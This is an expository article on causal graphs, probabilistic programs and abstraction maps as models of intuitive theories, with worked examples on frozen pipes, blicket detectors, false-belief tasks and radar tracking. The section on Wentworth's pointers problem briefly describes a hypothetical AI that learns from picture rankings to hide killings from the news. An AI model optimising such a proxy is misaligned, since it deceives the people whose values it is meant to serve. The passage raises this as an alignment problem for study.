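# Probabilistic programs and fixed causal graphs as models of intuitive theories

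## What are causal graphs, probabilistic programs and abstraction maps?

An intuitive theory is the informal causal knowledge of a domain, such as physics or other minds, that a person uses to predict, explain and imagine alternatives. Researchers write such knowledge down precisely in two main ways. A causal graph shows which variables depend on which others. A probabilistic program is code that makes random choices as it runs, so running it many times produces a spread of possible outcomes. An abstraction map connects two models of the same world, one detailed and one coarse. Researchers in AI alignment, who work on making AI systems pursue what people want, are interested in such maps because an AI's internal model of the world may look nothing like a person's.

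### Intuitive theories

Someone who sees a mug hanging halfway over the edge of a shelf expects the next push to send it to the floor. Even without having studied physics, they can explain that the mug fell because nothing was holding it up, and that it would have stayed on the shelf if the pushing had stopped sooner. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, intuitive physics typically includes beliefs like these, for example that objects support other objects and that pushing an object makes it move.

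An intuitive theory includes assumptions about what kinds of things exist, such as solid, bounded objects in physics or beliefs and desires in other minds. These assumptions can be wrong. Many people treat a moving object as though it contained a force that gradually runs out, which is closer to Aristotle's physics than to Newton's. Intuitive theories also have large gaps. People believe they know how a stapler works, but leave out critical parts of the mechanism when they have to explain it without a stapler in front of them. A formal model of someone's intuitive physics therefore has to reproduce their mistakes and gaps as well as their successes, which a correct physics simulator would not do.

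### A causal graph with three variables

Causal modelling began in the 1920s with the biologist Sewall Wright, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models*, and the computer scientist Judea Pearl wrote one of its two most influential modern treatments. The central object is the structural causal model, or SCM. Ibeling and Icard (2020), in *Probabilistic Reasoning across the Causal Hierarchy*, build it from these parts:

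- a set **U** of background variables, whose values come from outside the model;
- a set **V** of modelled variables;
- for each variable in **V**, a function that computes its value from the other variables;
- a probability distribution P over the values of **U**.

They also require an order on the modelled variables in which each function uses only variables earlier in the order. The values of the modelled variables can then be computed one at a time, in that order, once the background values are fixed.

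Their paper opens with the question of whether water pipes will freeze in winter. A small model of a house, with invented numbers, is enough to work out answers. Suppose that half of all nights are cold (C = 1). A thermostat is meant to turn the heating on (H = 1) only on cold nights, but one night in five it misreads the weather and does the opposite. A weak pipe freezes (F = 1) on any cold night, an ordinary pipe freezes only on cold nights when the heating is off, and a sturdy pipe never freezes. The owner does not know which kind the house has.

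```
C = U_C                           U_C = 1 with probability 0.5
H = C if U_H = 0, else 1 - C      U_H = 1 with probability 0.2
F = 1 if C = 1 and (U_F = weak, or U_F = ordinary and H = 0)
F = 0 otherwise                   U_F: weak 0.2, ordinary 0.6, sturdy 0.2
```

The graph of this model has three arrows: from C to H, from C to F and from H to F.

A prediction starts from something observed, for example that the heating is off, and gives the probability of something else, here a frozen pipe. The heating is off on half of all nights. Most of those nights are mild, but one in five is a cold night that the thermostat misread. The pipe then freezes unless it is sturdy, and the chance that it isn't sturdy is 0.8, so the probability of a frozen pipe when the heating is off is 0.2 × 0.8 = 16%. When the heating is on, the night is cold four times in five, but only a weak pipe freezes, and the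 chance that the pipe is weak is 0.2. The probability is therefore 0.8 × 0.2, which is also 16%. Someone who recorded the heating and the pipe but not the weather would conclude that heating makes no difference.

An intervention sets a variable to a value from outside, so that its usual causes no longer determine it. Ibeling and Icard define this as replacing the variable's function with a constant and leaving every other function unchanged. If the owner overrides the thermostat and switches the heating off, the state of the heating is no longer evidence about the weather. The night is still cold with probability 0.5, so the pipe freezes with probability 0.5 × 0.8 = 40%. With the heating forced on, the probability is 0.5 × 0.2 = 10%.

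| Probability that the pipe freezes | Heating on | Heating off |
|---|---|---|
| The owner only observes the heating | 16% | 16% |
| The owner sets the heating | 10% | 40% |

A counterfactual is a claim about what would have happened under an intervention, given what did happen. For example, suppose the heating was off and the pipe froze. Would it have frozen with the heating on? We first infer the background variables from the facts. The night must have been cold, and the pipe must be weak or ordinary, with odds of 0.2 to 0.6. We then set the heating to on and leave the background variables unchanged. Only a weak pipe still freezes, so the probability that it would have frozen is 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.6) = 25%. This differs from the 10% above because the frozen pipe is evidence about the weather and the pipe.

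*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2021) calls these three kinds of question seeing, doing and imagining. Each needs more information than the one before. For instance, if two variables always match because one causes the other, we have to intervene to find out which is the cause.

### Causal Bayesian networks

Many models in psychology and AI stop at the second kind of question. One example is a causal Bayesian network, a graph whose arrows form no cycles. *Local Characterizations of Causal Bayesian Networks* explains that such a network carries causal information as well as information about which variables are independent, so its user can infer the effects of interventions. Each variable has a table of probabilities instead of a function. The table for the pipe would give 80% for a cold night with the heating off, 20% for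 a cold night with the heating on, and zero for a mild night.

The table determines every number in the comparison of observing with setting, but not the counterfactual. A second house could have the same table if 80% of its pipes freeze on a cold night only when the heating is off, and the other 20% freeze only when it is on, perhaps because the boiler draws warm water away from them. In this house, a pipe that froze with the heating off would have survived with it on, so the probability that it would have frozen anyway is 0%, compared with 25% in the first house. Ibeling and Icard prove the general point with a pair of two-variable models that give the same probabilities under every intervention. The probability that changing the first variable from 0 to 1 would change the second in the same direction is one third in one model and zero in the other. This difference matters for intuitive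 theories because people often ask whether something would have happened anyway.

Both an SCM and a causal Bayesian network start from a list of variables. The list doesn't have to be finite, and Ibeling and Icard allow infinitely many variables. But Goodman, Tenenbaum and Gerstenberg (2014) point out in *Concepts in a Probabilistic Language of Thought* that the networks psychologists have usually worked with support inference only over a fixed finite set. Here, *fixed causal graph* means a model whose finite list of variables is chosen before the model is applied to any particular situation.

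### The same house as a program

van de Meent, Paige and colleagues (2018), in *An Introduction to Probabilistic Programming*, adopt a simple definition. A probabilistic program is an ordinary program with two additions: it can draw values at random, and it can condition on observations. The frozen pipe takes five lines.

```
cold    = flip(0.5)
misread = flip(0.2)
heating = (not cold) if misread else cold
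pipe    = draw(weak: 0.2, ordinary: 0.6, sturdy: 0.2)
frozen  = cold and (pipe == weak or (pipe == ordinary and not heating))
```

Here `flip(0.5)` comes out true half the time. Sampling means running the program, and each run produces one imaginary night. The execution trace of a run is the record of every random choice and value it produces. In one possible trace, cold is true, misread is true, heating is false, pipe is ordinary and frozen is true. Its probability is the product of the probabilities of its random choices, 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.6 = 6%. This program has twelve possible traces, and their probabilities add up to one.

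Conditioning means keeping only the traces that fit an observation. Goodman and colleagues define it by rejection sampling: run the program, discard the run if it contradicts the observation, and repeat until a run fits. Suppose we observe that the heating is off. Of 10,000 runs, about 5,000 have the heating on and are discarded. About 800 of the remaining 5,000 contain a frozen pipe, which gives the same 16% as the graph. Rejection sampling is easy to understand but often impractical, because if an observation occurs only once in a million runs, nearly a million runs are discarded for each one kept. Much of the work on probabilistic programming therefore goes into faster methods that approximate the same answer.

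Probabilistic programs are appealing because, in principle, if one can simulate a process, one can also reason backwards from an outcome to its possible causes. Van de Meent and colleagues describe a program that generates captchas, the distorted strings of letters that websites use to keep out bots. The program picks some letters and draws a distorted image of them. Conditioning the program on a given image gives a probability for each string that might have produced the image. If the distortion makes it unclear whether a letter is a B or an R, the probability is split between the two readings.

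So far the program has done nothing that a graph could not do. Now suppose that the house has an unknown number of pipes.

```
n = poisson(3)
frozen_pipes = 0
repeat n times:
    pipe = draw(weak: 0.2, ordinary: 0.6, sturdy: 0.2)
    if cold and (pipe == weak or (pipe == ordinary and not heating)):
        frozen_pipes = frozen_pipes + 1
```

The first line draws the number of pipes, a random whole number with a mean of three and no upper limit. Each run's trace contains one pipe type per pipe, so the number of types varies between runs. The program can also estimate the number of pipes. If four pipes freeze on a cold night with the heating off, the expected total is 4.6, because there may also be sturdy pipes that nobody has noticed.

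This is the first thing that a fixed causal graph cannot represent, because it would need a node for the first pipe, another for the second, and so on without end. Van de Meent and colleagues make the point with an almost identical program, which draws a random number and then flips that many coins. Unrolling its loop would take infinitely many nodes, so no compiler can turn the program into a finite graph, though a loop with a known maximum can be unrolled. Any run of the program that finishes uses only finitely many random choices, so methods that work by running the program still apply.

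Programs can also call themselves. Goodman and colleagues write a function for a person's eye colour that occasionally picks a colour at random but usually calls itself to get the eye colour of the person's mother or father. They describe the theory as false but perhaps intuitive. The function works for any named person without needing a list of people.

Gerstenberg and Tenenbaum (2017), in *Intuitive theories*, use programs of this general kind to model how people understand physics and other minds. Parab (2026), in *Towards a universal language of concepts*, argues that a short program can build any graph, so programs include graphs as a special case. That is true of what the formalisms can express, but it is weak evidence about psychology, because a person might still store only a small graph. A formalism that can express almost anything is also harder to prove wrong.

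In *Programs as causal models*, Chater and Oaksford (2013) argue that programs have a causal structure that supports counterfactuals, and that people use such models throughout perception, thought and language. Yet in a reply to Lake and colleagues, who had argued for building intuitive theories into AI, Chater and Oaksford objected that human knowledge is too sparse and self-contradictory to fit inside an intuitive theory. They proposed that people instead generalise flexibly from remembered examples. If they are right, neither a tidy graph nor a tidy program would accurately describe what people know.

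### Abstraction maps and the pointers problem

An abstraction map is a function from a detailed model to a coarser one, called the target. It takes each state of the detailed model to a state of the target, and each intervention on the detailed model to an intervention on the target. For example, a plumber's computer model of the pipe might track the water temperature at a thousand points, while the owner's model has a single variable, frozen or not. The map might send every state with a plug of ice somewhere in the pipe to "frozen", and the act of closing a particular relay in the boiler to "turn the heating on". A good map also has to preserve cause and effect, so that intervening and then abstracting gives the same result as abstracting and then intervening.

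The reason for wanting such a map from an AI to a person is a problem about values. Wentworth (2020) observes in *The Pointers Problem* that people mostly care about things they infer, such as trees, cars and the happiness of others, rather than the raw signals reaching their eyes and ears. In modelling terms, human values are a function of latent variables, which a person's model contains but the person never observes directly. People also care about the true values of those variables. Someone who wants a missing friend to be happy would not be satisfied with merely believing that the friend is happy.

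An AI that tries to help such a person has to know what the variables correspond to. In Wentworth's opening example, an AI shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks for a ranking. One world contains a genocide that the pictures do not show, so the person ranks it no lower than the others. The person ranks worlds lower when mass graves appear in news photographs, so the AI learns that killings should stay out of the news. Watching behaviour does not fix this, because the AI cannot infer from a person's choices how much they value the happiness of people those choices will never affect.

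There may also be no correspondence. For example, a person can care about the happiness of ghosts. If there are no ghosts, an AI with an accurate model of the world has no variable for their happiness, and the instruction to improve it has no clear meaning. Wentworth describes a dilemma in which an AI that adopts the person's model inherits its errors and predicts badly, while an AI that keeps its own model may have nothing in it that corresponds to what the person values. Some cases are more hopeful. The concept of a tree picks out a pattern that recurs all over the Earth, and even a very alien mind would predict better by noticing it. But we lack a general way to tell when a variable in one model corresponds to something in another, and to what. A follow-up post, *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations*, notes that people use "the pointers problem" for several related issues. This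 question of correspondence is the one that matters for abstraction maps.

One commenter on Wentworth's post doubted that anyone should impose a correspondence from outside. The commenter argued that people already have ways of coping when something they valued turns out not to exist, and that an AI should learn which of those ways people endorse on reflection. The objection is strong for ghosts, because no fact about the world determines what to substitute for them, but it doesn't remove the need for a map. A reply in the same thread suggested that a solution might describe when a person defers to the AI's model, and even that solution would have to specify how the AI's variables translate into the person's.

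Any such translation needs a formal description of the person's side, and Wentworth's description falls between the two formalisms. In his argument, the person's causal graph is written like a program, with parts that expand only when needed. This lets the person care about people they have never thought of, which a short, finite list of variables would not allow.

One question is whether a fixed causal graph or a probabilistic program better describes people's intuitive theories, and another is which of them can serve as the target of an abstraction map from an AI's model. The answers may differ, since a formalism can fit people well and still be a poor target if nobody can say what a correct map onto it would be.

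## How much of an intuitive theory fits in a fixed causal graph?

The case for graphs as models of intuitive theories comes largely from research on children. Gopnik, Glymour and colleagues proposed in *A theory of causal learning in children* (2004) that young children build "causal maps" of the world, and that causal Bayesian networks describe these maps well. The name comes from the spatial maps that animals build. An animal that has learned the layout of a maze can find its way through from a new starting point. Similarly, a child with a causal map can work out how to bring something about without having seen anyone do it.

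Gopnik and colleagues propose that children draw the conclusions that someone reasoning with a causal graph would draw, but they don't claim that children have such graphs in their heads.

### How events reveal a graph

Two assumptions connect a graph to the events it describes. Under the Markov condition, once we know the values of a variable's direct causes, we can learn nothing more about it from the other variables in the graph, except its own effects. Under faithfulness, when two variables are independent, they are independent because of the graph's structure. This rules out cases where two influences happen to cancel out exactly and hide a real connection.

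Gopnik and colleagues give the example of someone who sleeps badly after drinking wine, and who mostly drinks wine at parties. Perhaps parties lead to wine and wine leads to insomnia, or perhaps parties lead to both and the wine is harmless. In either case, wine and insomnia go together. But if wine causes the insomnia, the person will also sleep badly after drinking at home, and a party without wine will do no harm. If parties cause it, wine makes no difference once we know whether there was a party. The person can tell the two causal graphs apart by comparing past nights, or by going to a party without drinking and then drinking alone another night.

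### The blicket detector

To find out whether children reason like this, Gopnik and her colleagues used a box that lights up and plays music when someone puts certain blocks on it. They told three- and four-year-olds that the box was a "blicket machine" and that blickets make it go. (A hidden assistant controlled the box, but the children didn't guess this.) The experimenter then showed each child four trials with two blocks, A and B.

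| Trial | Blocks on the box | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | Music |
| 2 | B | Silence |
| 3 | A and B | Music |
| 4 | A and B | Music |

The graph that fits these trials has an arrow from A to the music and no arrow from B. In this graph, B is not even a weaker kind of blicket, although the box played in two of the three trials with B. The box played in all three trials with A, whether or not B was there, and it didn't play in the one trial without A, when B was there. So B makes no difference once we know about A. But A still matters once we know about B, because in the three trials with B, the box played only when A was there too.

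In a comparison task, A alone set off the box three times out of three, and B alone set it off two times out of three. Each block went with music exactly as often as before, but the causal graph now needs an arrow from B to the music.

| Task | Children who called A a blicket | Children who called B a blicket |
|---|---|---|
| B plays only alongside A | 96% | 41% |
| B plays on its own, two times in three | 97% | 81.5% |

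Children were therefore not just counting how often each block went with music. The 41% may reflect young children's habit of saying yes. When the experimenters instead asked 30-month-olds to choose a single blicket, 78% chose A in the first task, but the children split almost evenly in the second.

The children might still have been associating a word with a noise, without thinking that blocks cause anything. In another version, the experimenter put B on the box, which stayed silent, and took it off. She then put A on, and the music started. While it played, she added B and asked, "Can you make it stop?" The children had never seen anyone stop the music by removing a block, yet 75% of the time they removed only A. A causal map should make this kind of new intervention possible.

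### Could simple association explain the results?

The blicket results so far also fit a simpler theory. The Rescorla-Wagner rule, which psychologists developed to explain conditioning in animals, strengthens or weakens the link between a cue and an outcome each time the cue appears. If learning is fast enough, this rule gives A a strong link to the music and B a weak one.

An experiment by Sobel and colleagues, which Gopnik and colleagues describe, separates the theories better. Three- and four-year-olds twice saw two new blocks, A and B, set off the box together. Some then saw A set it off alone, and others saw A fail alone, but none saw B on its own. The children always called B a blicket when A had failed, but only 31% of the time when A had worked. The basic Rescorla-Wagner rule cannot explain this difference, because it doesn't change the strength of B's link to the effect on a trial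 where B is absent.

A short calculation shows why someone reasoning with graphs would change their mind about B. The children had already seen that about half of all blocks are blickets. Suppose a blicket always starts the music and nothing else does. Then four possibilities are equally likely: neither block is a blicket, only A is, only B is, or both are. Music with both blocks on the box rules out "neither", so the probability that B is a blicket rises from 1/2 to 2/3. If A then starts the music alone, "only A" and "both" remain, and the probability for B falls back to 1/2. If A alone doesn't start the music, just "only B" remains, and the probability becomes 1. The children's 31% is lower than the predicted 50%, but the change is in the predicted direction. A modified association rule can also produce this change by weakening a cue when the outcome occurs without it.

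Association rules work less well when nobody has said which event is the cause. Sixteen four-year-olds watched two puppets, X and Y, move together several times. The experimenter then visibly pulled Y up and down while X stayed still. If Y's movement caused X's, X should have moved too, so the arrow must run from X to Y. In these tasks, children picked X as the cause 78% of the time, compared with 31% when the experimenter put a rock in front of Y instead of moving it. Some children may have picked X only because they had ruled out Y, but an association rule that requires the cause to be specified in advance still makes no prediction about which puppet they should pick.

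Together, these experiments are good evidence that young children can infer a small graph from a few events. They are weaker evidence about whole intuitive theories, because the experimenters chose the variables and pointed them out. Four trials are also very few for inferring a graph from data alone. Gopnik and colleagues acknowledge that the graph-learning methods they discuss give the children's answers only if one assumes that a few trials are typical of many, or favors some graphs over others from the start.

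### Changing a theory by changing its graph

If an intuitive theory is a graph, then a child who changes theory should move from one graph to another. Goodman, Baker and colleagues (2006), in *Intuitive Theories of Mind*, applied this idea to a well-known test of how children understand belief. Sally puts her toy in a basket and goes out. While she is away, someone moves the toy to a box. Children are asked where she will look for it. Younger children tend to say the box, where the toy is. In their third or fourth year, children start to say the basket.

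```
Younger child:   World → Belief → Action ← Desire

Older child:     World → Belief → Action ← Desire
                           ↑
                     Visual access
```

World stands for where the toy is, and visual access for whether Sally could see it move. In both graphs, Sally looks where she believes the toy is if she wants it, and picks a place at random if she wants something else. The younger child's graph already has a node for belief, but its value always matches the world. In the older child's graph, belief is certain to match the world only if Sally saw the toy move. Otherwise she probably keeps her old belief, but there is a small chance she learns the truth some other way, for example from her sister.

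The starting assumptions in their simulations give Sally an average chance of 1 in 11 of wanting something other than the toy, and a chance of 1 in 6 of learning the truth without seeing the toy move. From these we can work out what each graph predicts when she hasn't seen it move.

| Where Sally looks | Younger child's graph | Older child's graph |
|---|---|---|
| Basket (where she left it) | 4.5% | 80.3% |
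| Box (where it is now) | 95.5% | 19.7% |

If Sally looks in the basket, the evidence favours the older child's graph by about 18 to 1, but if she looks in the box, it favours the younger child's graph by only about 5 to 1. Under the older child's graph, she might look in the box because someone told her where the toy was, but under the younger child's graph, she would look in the basket only if she didn't want the toy.

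Goodman and colleagues argue that children keep the simpler graph at first because the larger one has an extra unknown quantity, the chance of learning the truth some other way, and Bayesian inference penalises unneeded flexibility. This flexibility is rarely needed, because people usually know where things are. Each batch of experience in their simulation contains 27 events, only one of which involves a genuine false belief. The inference favours the simpler graph after the first batch, then the larger one as evidence accumulates. The timing depends on these made-up frequencies, so the simulation shows that a slow change could be rational, but not that children's actual experience would produce one.

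Goodman and colleagues then tested 49 children aged three and four, and excluded four who failed a memory check. Each child heard one story in which the character looked in the original place and another in which the character looked, as if psychic, in the new one. Fifteen children predicted the new place both times and twenty predicted the original place both times. The other ten changed their prediction between stories, all after a surprising outcome and all towards the older child's graph. The children's explanations also tended to match their predictions. One child who always predicted the new place explained Sally's choice of the basket with "well, that's where she wants to look".

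Ten children is a small group, but a general tendency to guess after a mistake wouldn't explain why none of them moved in the other direction. A larger gap, which Goodman and colleagues acknowledge, is that the model chooses between two graphs the researchers wrote, so it doesn't explain how a child comes to think of visual access as a variable.

### Do people obey the Markov condition?

In both graphs, the world affects what Sally does only through what she believes. Once we know that she wants the toy and thinks it is in the basket, the toy's real location shouldn't change our guess about where she will look. This follows from the Markov condition, and a person who violates it isn't reasoning as the graph requires.

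People sometimes violate the Markov condition. In a review chapter for the *Oxford Handbook of Causal Reasoning*, Samuel Johnson and Woo-kyoung Ahn conclude that beliefs about mechanisms, meaning how and why one event leads to another, can override it. Gopnik and colleagues half expected such results. They were almost certain that adults would make mistakes if asked outright which probabilities fit which graph. They compared this to vision, where people see depth correctly without being able to state the geometry. The comparison is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to refute, because a defender can attribute any wrong answer to explicit reasoning and any right answer to the unconscious system.

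Two other replies offer direct explanations of the violations. One is that people assume causes that nobody mentioned. Suppose a researcher tells people that parties cause both wine drinking and insomnia, and that wine doesn't cause insomnia. On party nights, insomnia should then be equally likely for guests who drank wine and guests who didn't. But a person may also assume that some parties run late. Suppose half of them do. At a late party, each guest has an 80% chance of drinking wine and an 80% chance of sleeping badly afterward, and at an early party both chances are 20%. Among all party nights, the chance of insomnia is then 68% for guests who drank wine and 32% for guests who didn't, because guests who drank wine are more likely to have been at a late party.

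This person follows the Markov condition perfectly in their own graph, which has an extra node for late parties, and seems to break it only when judged by the researcher's graph, which lacks that node. Gopnik and colleagues likewise note that the condition applies only to a set of variables that includes every shared direct cause of its members. The reply also fits Johnson and Ahn's conclusion, since someone who knows how a cause works will know what else might be involved. The reply's weakness is that a defender can always invent another hidden cause after seeing the results. To test the reply, a researcher would have to say in advance which hidden causes people assume, or rule them out in the instructions and see whether the violations shrink.

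The other reply is that people have the right graph but don't think through enough cases. Suppose the true chance of insomnia after any party is 60%, with or without wine. Someone might start by imagining a night on which everything happens or nothing does, change it to fit the facts they know, and reconsider the rest only half the time. For a party with wine, they start from a night with insomnia, so their estimate is 0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 60% = 80%. For a party without wine, neither night fits, so they might start from each one half the time. Their estimate is then 0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 60% = 55%. Their estimate depends on the wine even though their graph has no arrow from wine to insomnia. If this is the cause of the violations, more time to think should reduce them, while ruling out hidden causes should not.

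Neither reply depends on whether the person's knowledge is a graph or a program. A program that first samples whether there is a party, and then samples wine and insomnia separately, implies the same independence as the graph. Its defender could add a line for late parties, or suppose that people run the program too few times. Markov violations therefore count against the idea that people reason exactly and use only the variables a researcher gives them, but they give no reason to prefer programs to graphs.

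### One theory, many situations

A second difficulty with fixed graphs is that each one covers only a set number of people and objects. Programs with loops and functions are better placed to deal with this. Sally's graph has one person, one toy and two hiding places. If her brother is also looking for the toy, we have to add a second belief, desire and action. A child who understands Sally doesn't have to learn about minds again to understand her brother, but nothing in Sally's graph indicates that it applies to anyone else.

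Chandra, Ragan-Kelley and colleagues argue in *Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought* (2026) that one fixed graph cannot represent both a general theory of mind and a particular scene. A graph with one node each for belief, desire and action can express the general idea that beliefs and desires cause actions, but a graph of a particular scene needs separate nodes for each person's mental states. They compare this to electronics, where no single circuit diagram contains the theory of electromagnetism. Goodman and colleagues had already written that their own model would need to generalise over situations and people.

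Even if people simply copy the small graph for each new person, their theory also includes instructions for copying it, which are not in the graph. These instructions have to specify which parts to duplicate, which parts to share and which copies can affect each other. For example, Sally and her brother have separate beliefs, but there is only one toy.

### A grammar that generates graphs

*Intuitive Theories as Grammars for Causal Inference* (Tenenbaum, Griffiths and Niyogi, 2007) compares an intuitive theory to the grammar of a language. A grammar generates many sentences and helps a listener interpret them. Likewise, a causal grammar is a set of rules that generates many causal graphs, one for each situation in a domain.

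An earlier paper, Tenenbaum and Niyogi's *Learning Causal Laws* (2003), gives a grammar for the blicket detector that is short enough to write out in full.

```
Classes:  B (blocks), D (detectors)
Rule:     B → D
```

The rule allows only arrows from blocks to detectors, so blocks cannot set off other blocks, and detectors cannot set off anything. To generate a graph, we choose the number of blocks and detectors, then decide whether to include each allowed arrow. Here are two graphs that the rule can generate.

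```
Three blocks, one detector        Five blocks, two detectors

b1 → d1                           b1 → d1
b2 → d1                           b2 → d1, d2
b3                                b3
                                  b4 → d2
                                  b5 → d2
```

The first graph has four nodes. Blocks b1 and b2 are blickets, and b3 does nothing. The second graph has seven nodes because it adds two blocks and another detector. The new detector responds to a different set of blocks, which Tenenbaum and Niyogi call "gazzers". Block b2 is both a blicket and a gazzer. A fixed causal graph could describe either situation, but the first graph has no nodes for b4, b5 or d2. The grammar covers both situations with the same rule.

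The grammar also makes learning much easier. There are 543 ways to draw arrows among four nodes without creating a cycle, and about 1.1 billion ways among seven. The rule allows only 8 graphs in the first situation, because there are three possible arrows and each is either present or absent. In the second it allows 1,024, because there are ten. With two blocks and one detector it allows just four, the same four considered in the earlier calculation about block B. That calculation needed only a few trials because the rule had already excluded every other graph. The children needed this prior knowledge to learn from so little evidence, and the grammar is one way to write it down.

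A grammar can also guide someone towards a variable they haven't thought of. Tenenbaum and Niyogi describe a second grammar in which behaviours cause diseases and diseases cause symptoms, with no direct arrow from a behaviour to a symptom. Someone using this grammar who notices that factory workers often have chest pain will look for a disease that connects the two, and will suspect a new one if no disease they know of fits. Someone with only a fixed graph of known diseases would have no reason to prefer a new disease to a direct arrow from factory work to chest pain.

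*Learning Causal Laws* also tests whether people can learn such rules. Eleven people from the MIT community moved identical-looking squares around a screen and watched which squares lit up when two touched. Unknown to them, there were two classes of square, and every square in the first class lit up every square in the second. The experiment started with three squares and added three more in each of six rounds. In each round, participants rated from 0 to 10 how likely a new square was to light up others or be lit by them. They then touched it to one familiar square and rated it again.

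By the last round, participants could predict how a new square would behave with others after seeing a single touch. The new square belonged to the first class, and the average rating for whether it would light up one square in the second class rose from 5.1 to 8.7. The rating for whether a square in its own class would light it up fell from 4.5 to 0.3. Participants who had only memorised which pairs of squares lit up could not have made these predictions, because they had never seen the new square touch either of those squares. After the first three squares, participants had described how particular squares behaved, but at the end nine of the eleven described groups or classes.

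A two-node graph could still represent what the participants finally learned, with "a first-class square touches a second-class square" causing "the second-class square lights up". Tenenbaum and Niyogi argue that such a graph leaves out the hard part of the learning. The participants had to discover that there were two classes while working out which squares belonged to each, and standard methods for learning graphs start from variables that someone has already defined. This argument is convincing, but an experiment in which eleven adults learned one simple rule on a screen is weak evidence about how a child learns that beliefs and desires cause actions.

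Later, Griffiths and Tenenbaum's *Two Proposals for Causal Grammars* described two kinds of grammar. One, like the grammar above, sorts variables into categories. The other uses probabilistic logic to state what kinds of things exist and which laws they follow. Gopnik and Wellman's *Reconstructing constructivism* (2012) revised the original proposal about children to include abstract "framework theories" as well as specific causal hypotheses. On this view, a person uses their theory to build a fixed causal graph for a particular situation.

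Causal grammars are also limited, because everything they generate is still a graph. According to Chandra and colleagues, a Bayesian network can represent what Alice thinks, but not Alice working out what Bob has inferred, because this is an inference about another inference. A probabilistic program can express this kind of nested inference by running one model inside another. But an individual program, like an individual graph, describes a particular situation rather than the general theory. Chandra and colleagues propose that the theory lies in a specialised programming language for writing such programs.

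## How do people and programs reason about an unknown number of objects?

A causal grammar generates a graph only after someone has chosen how many objects there are. In the blicket experiments this was easy, because the blocks were on the table. But people often have to work out the number of objects. For example, when a radar screen shows several identical blips, nobody knows how many aircraft are in the sky, because some aircraft produce no blip and some blips come from no aircraft. *BLOG* (Milch, Marthi and colleagues, 2005) introduced a programming language of the same name, short for Bayesian logic, for such problems. BLOG programs are open-universe models, which don't fix in advance which objects exist or how many there are.

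Russell (2014), in *Unifying Logic and Probability*, gives an example in which we know only that William's father is Bill and that Junior's father is Bill. Under the usual database assumptions, that different names refer to different people and that everyone has a name, Bill has exactly two children. Without those assumptions, he could have any number from one upwards, because William and Junior could be the same person and Bill could have children nobody has mentioned.

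### A radar program

Russell's article includes a BLOG program for tracking aircraft over time. The version below covers a single radar sweep and uses invented numbers. The symbol `~` means "draw at random from".

```
1  #Aircraft ~ Poisson(3)
2  Position(a) ~ Uniform(region)
3  #Blip(Source = a) ~ Bernoulli(0.9)
4  #Blip ~ Poisson(0.3)
5  ScreenPosition(b) if Source(b) = null then ~ Uniform(region)
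6                    else ~ Normal(Position(Source(b)), error)
```

Line 1 is a number statement. Like the first line of the pipe program, it draws a number with a mean of three, but it also adds that many aircraft to the imagined world. Line 2 gives a position to every aircraft, however many there are. The letter `a` stands for any one of them.

In line 3, each aircraft produces one blip with probability 0.9 and otherwise none, and the program records the aircraft as the blip's source. Line 4 adds false blips, which have no source. The last two lines place each blip on the screen, close to its source if it has one and anywhere in the region if it doesn't.

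The radar operator sees the blips but not their sources. They can label one blip B1 and ask how fast "the source of B1" is moving without knowing which aircraft produced the blip, or whether any did. Conditioning keeps the program's runs that produce a screen like the operator's. B1 comes from the first aircraft in some of these runs, from the fourth in others, and from no aircraft in the rest.

Russell's full program adds lines for aircraft entering the region, moving and leaving. Other complications, such as aircraft that fly in formation, need only small changes. Milch and colleagues prove that every BLOG program whose variables don't depend on each other in a circle defines exactly one probability distribution over possible worlds, even when the number of objects has no upper limit.

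### From two blips to a number of aircraft

Suppose first that there are no false blips and the operator sees two blips. There must then be at least two aircraft. Before the sweep, two and three aircraft were equally likely, since a Poisson distribution with a mean of three gives each a probability of 0.224. With two aircraft, the chance of exactly two blips is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. With three, the radar could have missed any one of them, so the chance is 3 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.243. Two aircraft are therefore about 3.3 times as likely as three.

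A property of the Poisson distribution gives all the probabilities at once. If the number of aircraft is Poisson with a mean of 3 and the radar detects each with probability 0.9, then the number detected is Poisson with a mean of 2.7, the number missed is Poisson with a mean of 0.3, and the two numbers are independent. Seeing two blips therefore fixes the number detected at two without changing the distribution of the number missed. The probability that the radar missed no aircraft is e^(−0.3) = 0.741, the probability that it missed one is 0.3 × 0.741 = 0.222, and the probability that it missed two or more is the remaining 0.037.

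False blips make smaller numbers possible too. With an average of 2.7 real blips and 0.3 false ones per sweep, each blip has a 10% chance of being false. (Its position doesn't help, because the program spreads both aircraft and false blips evenly over the region.)

| Number of aircraft, given two blips | No false blips | 0.3 false blips per sweep |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.7% |
| 1 | 0% | 13.6% |
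| 2 | 74.1% | 64.0% |
| 3 | 22.2% | 18.6% |
| 4 or more | 3.7% | 3.1% |

When the screen is empty, there is still a 26% chance that at least one aircraft is in the region. When the screen shows ten blips and none are false, the chance of a missed aircraft is also 26%. The two chances are equal only because the model uses a Poisson distribution with a known mean. An operator who was unsure how busy the sky was would take ten blips as a sign of heavy traffic, and so would expect more missed aircraft.

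### Are two sightings of the same object?

In a single sweep, each aircraft produces at most one blip. Over several sweeps, the operator is also unsure whether two observations are of the same object, which is called identity uncertainty. People settle many such questions with background knowledge. In *Object discovery and identification*, Kemp, Jern and Xu imagine two photographs, one of Alice eating a sandwich beside a large statue and one of Bob doing the same. The statues look identical and so do the sandwiches. Most people would conclude that there is one statue but two sandwiches.

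Beliefs about how many objects there are and beliefs about which observations come from the same object depend on each other. *BLOG*, Ferris's lecture slides on the language of that name, describes an urn with an unknown number of balls, each equally likely to be blue or green. Someone draws a ball, records its colour, and puts it back, but records the wrong colour one time in five. Suppose the urn is equally likely to hold one ball or two. Before any colours are known, the probability that two draws produce the same ball is 75%. If the person records blue and then green, this falls to 66%, and the probability that there are two balls rises from 50% to 56%. The rise is small because a single ball would still give two different records 32% of the time.

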